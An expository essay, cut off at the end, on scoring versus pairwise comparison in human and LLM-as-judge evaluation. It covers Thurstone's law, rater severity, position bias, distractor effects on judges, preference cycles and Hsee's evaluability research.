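Commutativity doesn't prove that people judge ratios, because addition is commutative too. Suppose a listener treats "twice" as "add a certain amount" and "three times" as "add a larger amount". Applying both in either order would produce the same sound, but it needn't match the sound the listener would choose for "six times".

The problem goes back to Joseph Plateau, a Belgian physicist who asked eight artists to paint a gray midway between black and white. In 1872 he reported that their grays were almost identical. He assumed the artists had made the ratios between sensations equal, but they might have made the differences equal instead. If black and white produce sensations of 2 and 8, the midpoint is 4 for equal ratios (4/2 = 8/4) and 5 for equal differences (5 - 2 = 8 - 5).

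In 1954 Wendell Garner asked listeners to set a tone between two others, once so that the ratios between neighboring tones seemed equal and once so that the differences did. Narens recounts that 13 of 18 people chose the same tone both times. Warren Torgerson concluded in 1961 that people perceive only one quantitative relation between two stimuli, and that the experimenter decides whether to call it a ratio or a difference.

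Ellermeier and colleagues don't think this shows that people judge differences instead of ratios. In their 2003 experiment, listeners multiplied a tone's loudness and added a fixed interval to it, in both orders. The order made a detectable difference in only six of 24 conditions. In Narens's theory, this means both operations work on the same internal scale. It also means that the wording of an instruction doesn't determine what people do. A judge who calls an answer "twice as good" may mean the same thing as one who calls it "two points better".

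### Range, recent stimuli and number habits

Even a consistent listener's numbers depend on the circumstances. Ellermeier and Faulhammer fitted one power curve to adjustments that started at 40 decibels and another to adjustments that started at 55, and the second curve's exponent was 78% higher. Part of that difference may be real, since other evidence suggests that loudness grows faster at high levels. But the exponent also depends on the method. Stevens and Greenbaum found in 1966 that it could be at least twice as large when people adjusted stimuli to match numbers as when they gave numbers to stimuli.

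The range of stimuli also matters. In 1988, Lawrence Marks asked people for magnitude estimates of the loudness of tones at two pitches. He found that changing the range of loudness at each pitch changed which tones got equal estimates, and attributed this to how people chose their numbers. Schneider and Parker then found the same effect without asking for numbers, by having people judge which of two pairs of tones had the larger difference in loudness. Comparison therefore doesn't remove every distortion that appears in scores.

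Magnitude estimates drift toward what came before, as labels do. In a 1980 experiment that Stewart and Chater cite, the previous estimate accounted for two-thirds of the variation in the next when the two sounds were similar in loudness.

People also use numbers differently. Some stay between 1 and 10 while others go into the hundreds, and many prefer round numbers. Analysts can remove a difference in unit by dividing each person's numbers by that person's average. But if one person rates three items 10, 20 and 40 and another rates them 10, 40 and 160, this won't make them agree, because the second person's ratios are the squares of the first's. They agree only on the order, unless the analyst also assumes that both perceive the same ratios and rescales the numbers to fit. Asking for amounts of money, as Whitfill and Slocum do, at least gives everyone the same unit.

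### From sounds to text

Linguists adopted magnitude estimation to measure how acceptable sentences sound to native speakers. In *Magnitude Estimation of Linguistic Acceptability* (1996), Ellen Bard, Dan Robertson and Antonella Sorace argued that a short rating scale hides distinctions people can make. They asked people to rate sentences in proportion to a reference sentence, and found that numbers and drawn lines gave consistent results. This evidence has the same weakness as Stevens's matching evidence. It shows that people use numbers and lines consistently, but it doesn't show that a sentence given twice the number is twice as acceptable.

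Thomas Weskott and Gisbert Fanselow tested the claimed advantage in *On the Informativity of Different Measures of Linguistic Acceptability* (2011). They collected judgments of German sentences as yes-or-no answers, ratings on a seven-point scale and magnitude estimates, which let people choose any number. Magnitude estimation was no more informative than the simpler methods, and it was more likely to add variation unrelated to the sentences.

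In *A Test of the Cognitive Assumptions of Magnitude Estimation* (2011), Jon Sprouse found that judgments of sentence acceptability fail Narens's first condition, commutativity, which loudness judgments usually meet. One likely reason is that acceptability has no zero. Silence has no loudness, so it makes sense to call one sound twice as loud as another, but it is hard to say what sentence has no acceptability. The quality of an essay or a chatbot's answer seems to have the same problem.

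Results for search engines were more favorable. In *On Crowdsourcing Relevance Magnitudes for Information Retrieval Evaluation* (2017), Eddy Maddalena, Stefano Mizzaro and colleagues gathered more than 50,000 magnitude estimates of how relevant documents were to 18 search topics. On average, the estimates ordered documents consistently with experts' ratings on an ordinary graded scale, at a competitive cost. But when the researchers ranked search systems, the estimates put substantially different systems at the top than the graded ratings did.

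That difference arose partly because people disagreed about how much a given gap in relevance mattered. Magnitude estimation captured this disagreement, which a few fixed grades would miss, but this doesn't show that its ranking of systems was more valid. *On Fine-Grained Relevance Scales* (2018), by some of the same researchers, compared it with a 100-level scale and found that the 100-level scale had advantages over both coarse grades and unlimited numbers. People may need more than four or five grades without needing an open-ended scale.

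Magnitude estimation has produced more reliable and consistent ratings of generated text than traditional methods, but in a version that also involved comparison. In this version, which Jekaterina Novikova, Ondřej Dušek and Verena Rieser introduced in *RankME* (2018), raters saw several systems' outputs for the same input together and gave each a number relative to a reference. Because raters both chose their own numbers and saw the competing outputs, the advantage over an ordinary scale can't be credited to the free choice of numbers alone.

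## How comparison removes errors that two items share

Comparisons could be more reliable than scores even if people perceived amounts accurately. The scores of two outputs often share some error, such as a rater's harshness, and subtracting one score from the other removes that shared error. This explanation is statistical, so it applies to any judge, human or machine.

A simple model splits a score into four parts:

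score = quality + rater severity + prompt effect + noise

Severity is negative for a harsh rater and positive for a lenient one. The prompt effect shifts the scores of all outputs to a prompt by the same amount. For example, a judge may give low scores to all answers to a hard question. Noise is the random error in each score.

If one rater scores outputs A and B, and both answer the same prompt, the two scores contain the same severity and the same prompt effect. Subtracting leaves

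score of A - score of B = (quality of A - quality of B) + (noise in A - noise in B)

The difference between two outputs' scores still includes any difference in how harshly the raters score if different raters scored them, and any difference in how the prompts affect scores if the outputs answer different prompts.

Some errors remain even when one rater compares two answers to the same prompt. A rater's preference for long answers cancels out only if both answers are equally long. Disagreement between raters about what makes an answer good doesn't cancel out. Two examiners can be equally severe and still choose different essays because one values originality and the other accuracy. Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012), in *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement*, argue that comparison makes the bias of individual judges unimportant, but only if judges can perceive differences in quality using shared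 criteria.

### Thurstone's law

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, Thurstone worked out how much shared errors matter. He assumed that the same item seems better on some occasions than on others, and that a judge picks whichever item seems better at that moment. Judges' impressions vary more for some items than for others, and his *Psychophysical Analysis* gives the example of handwriting that is beautiful but unusual.

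Call the errors in the two items' apparent quality e₁ and e₂, and suppose each averages zero over many occasions. The variance of an error is then the average of its square. The error in the difference is e₁ - e₂, and

(e₁ - e₂)² = e₁² + e₂² - 2e₁e₂

Averaging each term gives

variance of the difference = variance of e₁ + variance of e₂ - 2 × covariance

The covariance is the average of e₁ × e₂, which is positive if the two errors tend to be high or low together. If the errors have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and correlation r, the covariance is rσ₁σ₂.

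The last step connects this to wins and losses. If the first item wins a proportion p of the comparisons and the errors follow a normal distribution, the gap in quality must be x standard deviations of the difference, where x is the point below which a proportion p of a standard normal distribution lies. The law, as Thurstone wrote it in *Three Psychophysical Laws*, is therefore

S₁ - S₂ = x √(σ₁² + σ₂² - 2rσ₁σ₂)

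where S₁ and S₂ are the items' qualities. The minus sign is the reason shared errors help. If both items had exactly the same error every time, the difference would contain no error at all, and the judge would always choose the better item while being wrong about the quality of each.

Thurstone described two reasons errors might be correlated. A judge in a generous mood sees more merit than usual in both specimens, which makes the correlation positive. But an unusually fine specimen can make the one beside it look worse, which makes the correlation negative and adds error to the difference. Thurstone expected this contrast to be slight for complex items such as handwriting, and thought a correlation of zero was usually a safe assumption for them. He had to make some assumption about the correlations, because if each pair had its own, there would always be more unknowns than equations. The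 simplest version of the law, Case V, also assumes that every item has the same spread.

In *Relationships Between the Thurstone and Rasch Approaches to Item Scaling* (1978), Andrich reconciled a correlation of zero with what Thurstone wrote about moods by giving the judge's mood its own term, like the severity term above. This term cancels when the judge compares two items, and the remaining errors can be uncorrelated.

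British exam boards came to prefer comparisons partly for this reason. According to *Paired Comparison Methods* (Bramley, 2007), boards used to check that their standards matched by asking examiners whether another board's exam scripts were above, at or below their own board's standard. The answers depended on how high a standard each examiner had in mind, which doesn't affect a choice between two scripts.

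### A worked example

Suppose outputs A and B answer the same prompt, and A is better by 0.5 points. Raters' severity varies with a standard deviation of 1, and the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 0.5. If a different rater scores each output, each score has an error variance of 1² + 0.5² = 1.25. The errors are independent, so the difference between the scores has a variance of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 1.58. The true gap is 0.5/1.58 = 0.32 standard deviations, so A scores higher about 62% of the time.

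If one rater scores both outputs, the rater's severity cancels out of the difference, which then has a variance of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.71. The gap is now 0.71 standard deviations, and A scores higher about 76% of the time. The two errors have a correlation of 1/1.25 = 0.8, so Thurstone's formula gives the same variance, 1.25 + 1.25 - 2 × 0.8 × 1.25 = 0.5.

| How raters score the outputs | Standard deviation of the difference | Correct order |
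|---|---|---|
| A different rater for each output | 1.58 | 62% |
| One rater, on two different days | 1.22 | 66% |
| One rater, in one sitting | 0.71 | 76% |
| Five different raters for each output, averaged | 0.71 | 76% |

The second row assumes that half the variance in severity comes from the rater's mood that day. The effect of mood would cancel if the rater saw both outputs together, but not if they scored them a week apart.

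Except for errors caused by mood, the shared errors cancel even if the rater doesn't see the outputs together. If one rater scores both in the same sitting, subtracting one score from the other removes the same errors as a comparison. Cancellation alone therefore doesn't show that seeing outputs together improves judgment. If a study shows that one rater's comparisons are more reliable than different raters' scores, the reason may be only that raters differ in severity.

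Peer review at NIPS, a machine-learning conference, offers a rough check, because reviewers both scored and ranked papers in 2016. *Design and Analysis of the NIPS 2016 Review Process* (2017) found that reviewers' rankings were about as consistent with each other as their scores were, and that the median of a reviewer's scores for a paper's features agreed with the ranking in about 90% of cases. We would expect this if each reviewer's severity cancels in both. But the reviewers may also have adjusted their rankings to fit their scores.

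A language-model judge that scores every output is also a single rater, so its severity can't change their order. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that such judges differed greatly in severity when scoring essays, by a third of the score range in one set. These differences mattered when the scores were used as absolute values, but the paper couldn't show that they changed which judges agreed best with human markers.

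Statistical methods can also remove the effect of raters' severity when different raters judge items one at a time. Andrich showed this for people who agree or disagree with statements, and the same algebra works for raters who accept or reject outputs. Suppose A has a quality of 1.0, B has a quality of 0.4, and a rater's chance of accepting each follows the Bradley-Terry curve, with the rater's bar in place of the second item's quality. A rater with a bar of 0 accepts exactly one of the two about 45% of the time, and a stricter rater with a bar of 2 does so about 35% of the time. When either rater accepts exactly one, it is A about 65% of the time, which is how often A would beat B in a direct comparison. The bar cancels out of this percentage, but a rater who accepts both outputs or rejects both gives no information about their order.

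### What a comparison throws away

A comparison gives at most one bit of information and discards the margin. When two items are evenly matched and the measured difference between them is noisy, knowing only which is ahead keeps about 64% (2/π) of the statistical information about the gap. Scores contain both the order and the margin, but that doesn't necessarily make them more informative.

*Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (2018) proves that raters' scores can be useful for more than their order, even if raters use the scale in unknown and arbitrary ways. Many researchers think that only the order of each rater's scores is worth keeping in that case. Suppose a harsh rater would give A a 2 and B a 1, while a lenient rater would give A a 9 and B an 8. If each rater scores only one output, chosen at random, neither has ranked anything, so a method that uses only rankings will pick the better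 output half the time.

Suppose a harsh rater scores one of two outputs and a lenient rater scores the other, with the assignment made at random. If the harsh rater gets A, the better output, B leads by 8 to 2. If the lenient rater gets A, A leads by 9 to 1. Always choosing the higher score therefore picks A only half the time. A method can do slightly better by using the size of the lead, which is larger when A is ahead. For example, it could choose the higher-scoring output with a probability of 50% plus 5 percentage points for each point of the lead. It would then choose A 20% of the time in the first case and 90% in the second, an average of 55%.

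### How noisy scores must be before comparisons win

The argument that scores must be more informative assumes that people compare two items by scoring both and then subtracting. Shah and colleagues tested this with seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid jobs. For each task, they randomly assigned 100 people either to give numbers or to say which of two items had the larger number. They then converted each person's numbers into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive answers was higher, and counted a tie as half an error.

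| Task | Errors in comparisons | Errors in order of numbers | Median time, comparing | Median time, giving numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Estimating areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Counting spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Guessing ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Estimating distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
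| Judging the pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Rating the relevance of images | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

The taglines and images had no right answers, so for those two tasks the errors are disagreements between people. Comparisons had fewer errors in all seven tasks, though the difference was small for taglines. Severity can't explain this, because each pair of numbers came from the same person. Comparisons may have been less noisy because people can know that one pair of cities is further apart than another without having a good idea of either distance. Ties may also account for part of the difference.

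Less noise per judgment doesn't settle the matter, because each comparison still gives less information. Shah and colleagues therefore calculated how accurately the best possible method could recover the items' qualities. With n judgments spread evenly over d items, the average squared error per item in the worst case is

- for scores, dσ_c²/n
- for comparisons, between 0.0008κ × dσ_o²/n and (5/κ²) × dσ_o²/n

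Here σ_c and σ_o are the standard deviations of the noise in a score and in a comparison, respectively. κ is at most 1/4 and shrinks as the range of possible qualities grows relative to the noise. Both errors depend on d and n in the same way, so which method is better depends on the noise, not on the number of items or judgments.

The bounds are too far apart to locate the threshold exactly. Even with κ at 1/4, scores must be about nine times as noisy as comparisons before the bounds guarantee that comparisons do better, and less than a seventieth as noisy before they guarantee that scores do better. For many items of similar quality, a standard large-sample approximation is more useful. It puts the threshold at σ_c² = 0.79σ_o², so comparisons do better when the noise variance in scores is higher than that.

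In the worked example, a comparison by one rater has a noise variance of 0.5, so comparisons work better when the variance of the scores is above 0.39. Scores from different raters have a variance of 1.25, well above that threshold. But if one rater scores everything, the variance is only 0.25, and scores work better. This assumes that an output's quality is equally hard to perceive in both tasks. The Mechanical Turk results suggest that it often isn't, so Shah and colleagues recommend trying both methods on a few items with known answers before choosing one.

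They also tested pooling the judgments of five people. Comparisons gave a lower squared error than numbers for distances between cities (0.168 against 0.330) and piano notes (0.444 against 0.508). Numbers did slightly better for spelling mistakes (0.350 against 0.358), but this difference is tiny compared with the variation between random groups of five. Comparisons recovered the order better in all three tasks. For distances, the correlation with the true order was 0.547 with comparisons and 0.085 with numbers. Since everyone in a group gave numbers for the same items, differences in severity shifted every item's average equally and can't explain this gap. People whose numbers are unusually spread out may have dominated the averages, whereas comparisons give each person one vote per pair.

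The choice of pairs also affects how accurate the estimates are. In *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) showed that if people compare all possible pairs, or every item with one central item, the total squared error grows in proportion to d²/n, where d is the number of items and n is the number of comparisons. If they compare each item only with its neighbors in a line, the error grows at least as fast as d³/n, because errors build up along the chain. For a fixed number of comparisons, doubling the number of items then multiplies the error by at least eight, rather than by four as in the first two designs.

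### The pooling hypothesis

Comparative judgement, an exam-marking method that builds a scale from many comparisons of pairs of scripts, may work well because each script is judged many times. Examiners usually mark an essay once, whereas a comparative judgement exercise may include it in more than a dozen comparisons. In *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?* (2018), Benton and Gallacher propose that the method works because it pools these quick judgments and fits a statistical model that allows for differences between judges. *The concurrent validity of comparative judgement outcomes compared with marks* explains that proponents instead credit comparing scripts side by side, because people are better at relative judgments than absolute ones.

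Pooling alone could be enough. In the worked example, averaging five different raters' scores for each output gives the correct order 76% of the time, the same as using one rater's scores for both outputs. Pooling also reduces the noise that remains after shared errors cancel, so if five raters each scored both outputs, the averages would be in the right order about 94% of the time.

Pooling judgments may matter more than fitting a statistical model to them. *Comparative judgement without the fancy statistics* reanalyzed published studies using raw scores from the comparisons instead of a fitted model. Reliability and validity fell in only about a fifth of cases. The raw scores still pooled many judgments of each item, so this result isn't evidence against pooling.

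A test of the hypothesis has to keep the number of judgments and the analysis the same and change only whether judges see two essays together. Benton and Gallacher designed such a test using exam essays that many examiners had already marked one at a time. For each pair that a judge had compared, they took one examiner's marks for the two essays and counted the higher mark as a win, choosing at random if the marks were equal. They then fitted the same kind of model to these artificial comparisons as to the real ones. Because both marks in an artificial comparison come from the same examiner, that examiner's severity cancels there too.

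If the real comparisons predict students' results in other English assessments clearly better than the artificial ones, pooling isn't the whole explanation, and seeing essays together probably improves judgment. If the two predict equally well, the result is consistent with the hypothesis, and the advantage of comparison over a single mark comes from pooling, cancellation and the model. Comparison could still be worthwhile in that case if each judgment takes less time than a mark, because examiners could then make more of them.

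## The case that comparison magnifies irrelevant differences

Comparison doesn't cancel a judge's bias toward a feature that only one answer has, such as a confident tone or first place in the prompt:

apparent difference = difference in quality + bias from irrelevant features + noise

Irrelevant features distort comparisons most when two outputs are nearly equal on what matters. In the worked example, the rater's comparisons have noise with a standard deviation of 0.71. Suppose answer A is better by 0.2 points, but B sounds more confident and the rater gives it 0.5 undeserved points for that. The rater then picks A only about 34% of the time, compared with 61% without the bias. If A were better by 2 points, the rater would still pick it about 98% of the time.

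The same bias would remain if the rater scored both answers and subtracted, so the bias alone is not a reason to prefer scoring. One argument against comparison is that a verdict records even a tiny lead as a full win, whereas two scores can be close or equal. Another is that seeing two answers side by side draws the rater's attention to whatever differs between them, so tone or length counts for more than it would in a separate score. Training a model on such verdicts then rewards tone and length too.

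### Adding confidence, wordiness and flattery

Tripathi and colleagues tested the objection by having a language model make answers more assertive, more wordy and complex, or more flattering, without changing their facts. They call these features distractors. Their judges were four open models from 2024, a small and a large version of both Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. All four are now well behind the best models.

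One test used MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions with answers from six chatbots. The judge first chose between two answers. The researchers then added one of three distractors to the less preferred answer and asked again. The preference flipped in about 35% of cases when the judge compared the answers directly, but in only about 9% when it scored each answer separately. The three distractors had about the same effect.

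The other test used 400 prompts that each combined a question with three formatting instructions, such as to use a set number of paragraphs or include certain keywords. A program could check whether an answer followed them. The researchers told the judges to consider only the formatting, and gave them an answer and its rewritten version. Both followed all three instructions, so the right verdict was a tie. The judges usually gave the two versions equal scores, but they almost never called a tie when comparing them, although the prompt offered that option. Assertiveness swayed the larger judges most easily, while the smaller ones often favored wordiness.

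| Judge | Flips with scores | Flips with comparisons | Ties with scores | Ties with comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.3% | 32.8% | 84.6% | 2.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.8% | 37.8% | 93.2% | 3.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 10.2% | 38.0% | 86.5% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 8.9% | 32.3% | 88.0% | 7.3% |

On MT-Bench the researchers measured how often the judge changed its verdict, but not whether either verdict was right, so the flip rate isn't an error rate. Rewriting a weak chatbot's answer may also make it clearer, and any rewording might change a judge's verdict on a close pair. The ties are stronger evidence because a program had confirmed that both versions followed the instructions.

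### Stable scores and insensitive scores

A judge that gave every answer a 5 would look perfectly robust in both tests and be useless.

Whole-number scores can have a milder form of this problem. Suppose a judge would rate answer A 6.2 and answer B 5.6 before rounding, so both get a 6. If confident wording raises B to 6.4, B overtakes A, but both still get a 6. Rounding hides the bias, but it also hid A's real lead. The high tie rates suggest that the judges often gave both answers the same whole number, since averages weighted by probability would rarely match exactly.

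Tripathi and colleagues also ran a test that a judge would fail if it gave every answer the same score. They paired an answer that followed all three formatting instructions with one that broke one, two or three of them. Without distractors, the two larger judges could usually identify the better answer by either method, especially when the other answer broke several instructions. When the researchers made only the worse answer more assertive, comparisons became much less accurate, particularly if that answer broke just one or two instructions, while the accuracy of scores barely changed.

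So the scores did reflect broken instructions, and insensitivity can't explain all of their robustness. But this test covered only assertiveness, and a broken formatting instruction is a fairly obvious fault, so the test doesn't show that scores can reflect subtler differences in quality.

Another of their experiments gives reason for doubt. The researchers ranked the six MT-Bench chatbots by Elo, once from comparisons and once from scores converted into wins and losses. They then made the answers of the three lowest-ranked chatbots more assertive. Those chatbots climbed sharply in the comparison-based ranking and moved less in the score-based one. But even before the change, the score-based ranking had put GPT-4 in the bottom three, below Alpaca-13B, a far weaker model, so being harder to manipulate didn't make it a good ranking.

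### Answers designed to mislead

Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, tested judges' accuracy directly against human preferences. They used 319 pairs from LLMBar-Adversarial, in which one answer follows the instruction and the other looks better but doesn't follow it. They also used two sets of ordinary pairs, from MT-Bench and the chat section of RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. The table shows how often four OpenAI models agreed with people.

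| Judge | Adversarial pairs: scores | Adversarial pairs: comparisons | MT-Bench: scores | MT-Bench: comparisons | RewardBench: scores | RewardBench: comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 52% | 36% | 52% | 61% | 76% | 88% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78% | 68% | 62% | 67% | 92% | 96% |
| GPT-4 | 83% | 78% | 55% | 68% | 89% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 86% | 52% | 69% | 90% | 94% |

Scores were more accurate than comparisons on the adversarial pairs but less accurate on the ordinary ones. The MT-Bench scores were whole numbers, so ties may have made them somewhat less accurate. But on RewardBench, where the researchers weighted the scores by probability and ties were rare, comparisons still did better.

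GPT-3.5-Turbo's comparisons were right on only 36% of the adversarial pairs, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Random error alone wouldn't produce that, so the judge must have favored something about the misleading answers. Scoring beat comparison on these pairs by 16 percentage points with GPT-3.5-Turbo, but by only 2 with GPT-4o. Stronger judges may be less affected, although in Tripathi and colleagues' flip test Llama's 70B model did worse than its 3B model. All of these judges date from 2024 or earlier, so the size of the effect in current models is uncertain.

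Judges sometimes chose the worse answer even after noticing its faults. Jeong and colleagues asked a judge to explain the strengths and weaknesses of both answers before choosing, then read its explanations for 100 wrong verdicts. In 64 of them, the judge had correctly described what was wrong with the worse answer.

One instruction was to give an example that illustrates artificial intelligence. The worse answer listed many applications, from self-driving cars to fraud detection, and the better one described a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room. When GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote about the two answers together, it chose the list for its breadth. When it wrote about each answer separately first, it accounted for the request for a single example and chose the vacuum cleaner.

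As a remedy, Jeong and colleagues propose that the judge write an assessment of each answer without seeing the other, then compare the two using both assessments. On adversarial pairs, this raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy from 36% to 54% and GPT-4o mini's from 68% to 78%, while GPT-4 gained 3 points and GPT-4o almost nothing. On MT-Bench, it lowered the results of GPT-4o mini and GPT-4 by about 3 points each and made little difference to the other two.

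To find out why it worked, the researchers had judges write assessments in the same format while seeing both answers. GPT-3.5-Turbo then reached only 38%, and GPT-4o mini 69%. For these two judges, the benefit came from assessing each answer without seeing the other, which supports the idea that the second answer distracts the judge. GPT-4o did equally well either way.

### Position bias

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favor an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found it in every judge tested, and most favored the first answer. Some newer judges favor the second. *BayesJudge* (2026) examined pairs of summaries where the judge's choice depended on their order. Claude Haiku 4.5 had 908 such pairs, and it picked whichever summary came second in 794 of them and whichever came first in one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash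 had 142 and favored the second position much less strongly.

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) had three small models judge 1,120 pairs of answers in both orders. The two verdicts conflicted for 76.2% of pairs with Llama 3 8B, 44.4% with Qwen3 4B and 25.3% with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

Position bias is strongest when the answers are close in quality, according to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026). The Bradley-Terry model shows why. As *DIAL* (2026) notes, analysts can add the effect of order to it:

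P(A beats B when A comes first) = 1 / (1 + exp(-(a - b + c)))

Here c is the advantage of coming first, and it changes sign when A comes second. Suppose A is better by 0.2 and c is 1. The judge picks A about 77% of the time when it comes first, but only 31% of the time when it comes second. If A were better by 2, the judge would usually pick it in either order, about 95% of the time when it comes first and 73% when it comes second.

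The standard remedy is to ask in both orders and average the results. *Who can we trust?* does this with the judge's probabilities:

corrected chance that A wins = (chance when A is first + chance when A is second) / 2

For the close pair above, this gives 54%, almost the same as the 55% an unbiased judge would give. A developer who sees only the verdicts can instead count a win when the same answer wins both times, and a tie otherwise. But if a judge nearly always picks the second answer, almost all the results will be ties. Asking twice removes the bias but doesn't make such a judge better at identifying the good answer. Some developers try to fix the judge itself by rewarding it during training for correct verdicts that stay the same in both orders.

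Swapping the order of the answers also doesn't correct for the influence of tone or length, because each answer keeps its tone and length in either position. Tripathi and colleagues ran every comparison in both orders, so position bias can't explain their flips.

Scores don't depend on which answer comes first, but they can depend on the order of other parts of the prompt. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) ranked answers by rubric scores, first with the rubric in a fixed order and then with a balanced mix of orders. With GPT-OSS-120B, the least biased judge tested, the top-ranked answer changed in 21% to 38% of cases.

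### Preference cycles

A judge's verdicts can contradict each other if different features decide different comparisons. For example, a judge might prefer A to B for its tone, B to C for its length, and C to A for its accuracy. Quality scores can't reproduce this preference cycle, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for cycles among three models' answers to the same prompt. When GPT-4-Turbo was the judge, cycles occurred on about 4% of prompts if the three models were clearly unequal, and on 8.5% if they were similar. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate was 21% to 23% regardless of how similar the models were. That is only slightly below the 25% expected from flipping a coin for each pair, since two of the eight possible sets of verdicts are cycles.

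Position bias partly caused the cycles. For over 96% of prompts, at least one of GPT-3.5-Turbo's three verdicts depended on the order of the answers. Asking in both orders, rather than choosing one at random, produced 17% to 44% fewer cycles with GPT-4-Turbo but slightly more with GPT-3.5-Turbo. GPT-4-Turbo also produced cycles on prompts where none of its verdicts depended on order. Xu and colleagues suggest that the judge's criteria shift from pair to pair when the answers are close.

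Two obvious fixes led to more cycles. Letting the judge declare ties also increased position bias, while having it reason step by step reduced position bias.

Most of these contradictions average out over many prompts. When GPT-4-Turbo judged 20 models, Xu and colleagues found no outright cycles in the overall win rates. But many leaderboards rank models by how often they beat one baseline model, and when the researchers changed the baseline, only 61% of models kept their rank on average. Comparing every model with every other and fitting a Bradley-Terry model gave a ranking closer to Chatbot Arena's, which comes from people's votes.

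Cycles can be far more common with weaker judges. *Who can we trust?* used eight small open models to judge which chatbot replies were more engaging, and reports an average cycle rate of 44%. Each conversation had six possible replies, which form 20 sets of three. If a judge gives one verdict per pair, at most 8 of those sets (40%) can be cycles. The 44% therefore seems to include cases where a judge changed its verdict when the same two replies were shown in the opposite order.

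### Seeing items alone and together

Studies of people show that comparison can also correct a judgment by drawing attention to a difference that matters. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students to imagine they were music majors shopping for a used music dictionary. One had 10,000 entries and looked like new. The other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the larger dictionary. Among students who saw only one, those who saw the smaller dictionary offered more. This last difference was statistically weak (p = 0.1), but the change between the two conditions was clear (p < 0.001).

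Hsee's explanation is that some features are hard to evaluate without a comparison. Most students don't know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but everyone knows that a torn cover is bad. People who see only one dictionary therefore rely on the cover, while people who see both can tell that one has twice as many entries, which matters more for looking things up. Hsee (1998) found a similar reversal with ice cream. People valued an overfilled cup with 7 ounces more than an underfilled cup with 8, but only if they saw the cups separately.

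In another experiment by Hsee, shoppers considered two CD players. One had less sound distortion (0.003% against 0.01%), while the other held 20 discs instead of 5. Hsee and colleagues give the average prices people offered:

| What people knew about distortion | How they saw the players | Player with better sound | Player that held more discs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower is better | Together | $228 | $204 |
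| Lower is better | Separately | $212 | $256 |
| The usual range is 0.002% to 0.012% | Together | $222 | $186 |
| The usual range is 0.002% to 0.012% | Separately | $222 | $177 |

Once people knew the usual range, they preferred the player with better sound even when they saw only one player. So people who judge items separately may do badly because they don't know what is typical, and telling them can replace showing them a second item.

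Comparison can also make a small difference seem too important. In *Distinction Bias*, Hsee and Zhang (2004) asked students to imagine selling a book of their own poems and to rate their happiness from 1 to 9. Students who considered several sales figures together predicted average ratings of 3.34 for selling 80 copies, 6.26 for 160 and 8.54 for 240. Students who considered only one figure gave average ratings of 7.14, 7.57 and 7.86 for the same sales. An author normally experiences one outcome, so the separate ratings are probably closer to how the author would feel. Anvari and colleagues reproduced this finding in 2021, though the *Distinction Bias* entry in FORRT's atlas of replications lists their replication of the paper as mixed overall.

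Giving each output its own score doesn't make a judge immune to tone either. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), people rated model outputs from 1 to 5, and their ratings of quality had a correlation of 0.68 with a different group's ratings of assertiveness. People who checked the outputs for factual errors also missed more of them when the wording was assertive. The correlation doesn't prove that tone raised the ratings, since better answers may deserve a more assertive tone. The raters also saw two outputs at a time, so the study doesn't show what happens when they see one alone.

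### When comparison directs attention well

Hsee's explanation also fits the results for language models, although Hsee tested only people. Comparison gives more weight to features that are hard to evaluate alone, whether or not they matter. The number of entries in a dictionary is one such feature, and it does matter. How confident an answer sounds may be another, because a mildly confident tone doesn't stand out until it is next to a more hesitant one. But a judge can check whether an answer has exactly three paragraphs without seeing a second answer, so for that kind of requirement the second answer adds little useful information and can distract the judge.

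Comparison should therefore help most when the outputs differ in something important that has no obvious standard, such as how thorough an explanation is or how coherent a story is. It is riskier when the outputs are nearly equal in quality, when one was written to impress the judge, or when the task has requirements the judge can check one answer at a time. In those cases a developer can have the judge check each answer separately before comparing, as Jeong and colleagues did. For features that are hard to judge in a single answer, a scoring prompt could include examples of poor, typical and excellent answers. These would give the judge a standard, as the usual range of distortion did for Hsee's shoppers.

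## The case that order alone is too little information

Suppose a developer has to choose between two versions of a model. Version A corrects a dangerous error in a medical answer. Version B leaves the error in place but improves the spelling and style of its answers to two other prompts. A judge who compares the versions prompt by prompt records one win for A and two for B, so counting wins selects B. Whitfill and Slocum, who give this example, value the medical correction at 100 and each stylistic improvement at 0.2, which puts A ahead by 100 to 0.4.

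A better judge wouldn't help, because all three verdicts are right. The verdicts leave out how large each improvement is. They also leave out how good either answer is on its own, which doesn't matter in this example but does in others.

### An arbitrary constant for each prompt

Let r(x, y) be the reward for answer y to prompt x, and add any number c(x) that depends only on the prompt:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x)

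For two answers to the same prompt, the constant cancels:

r′(x, y₁) - r′(x, y₂) = r(x, y₁) - r(x, y₂)

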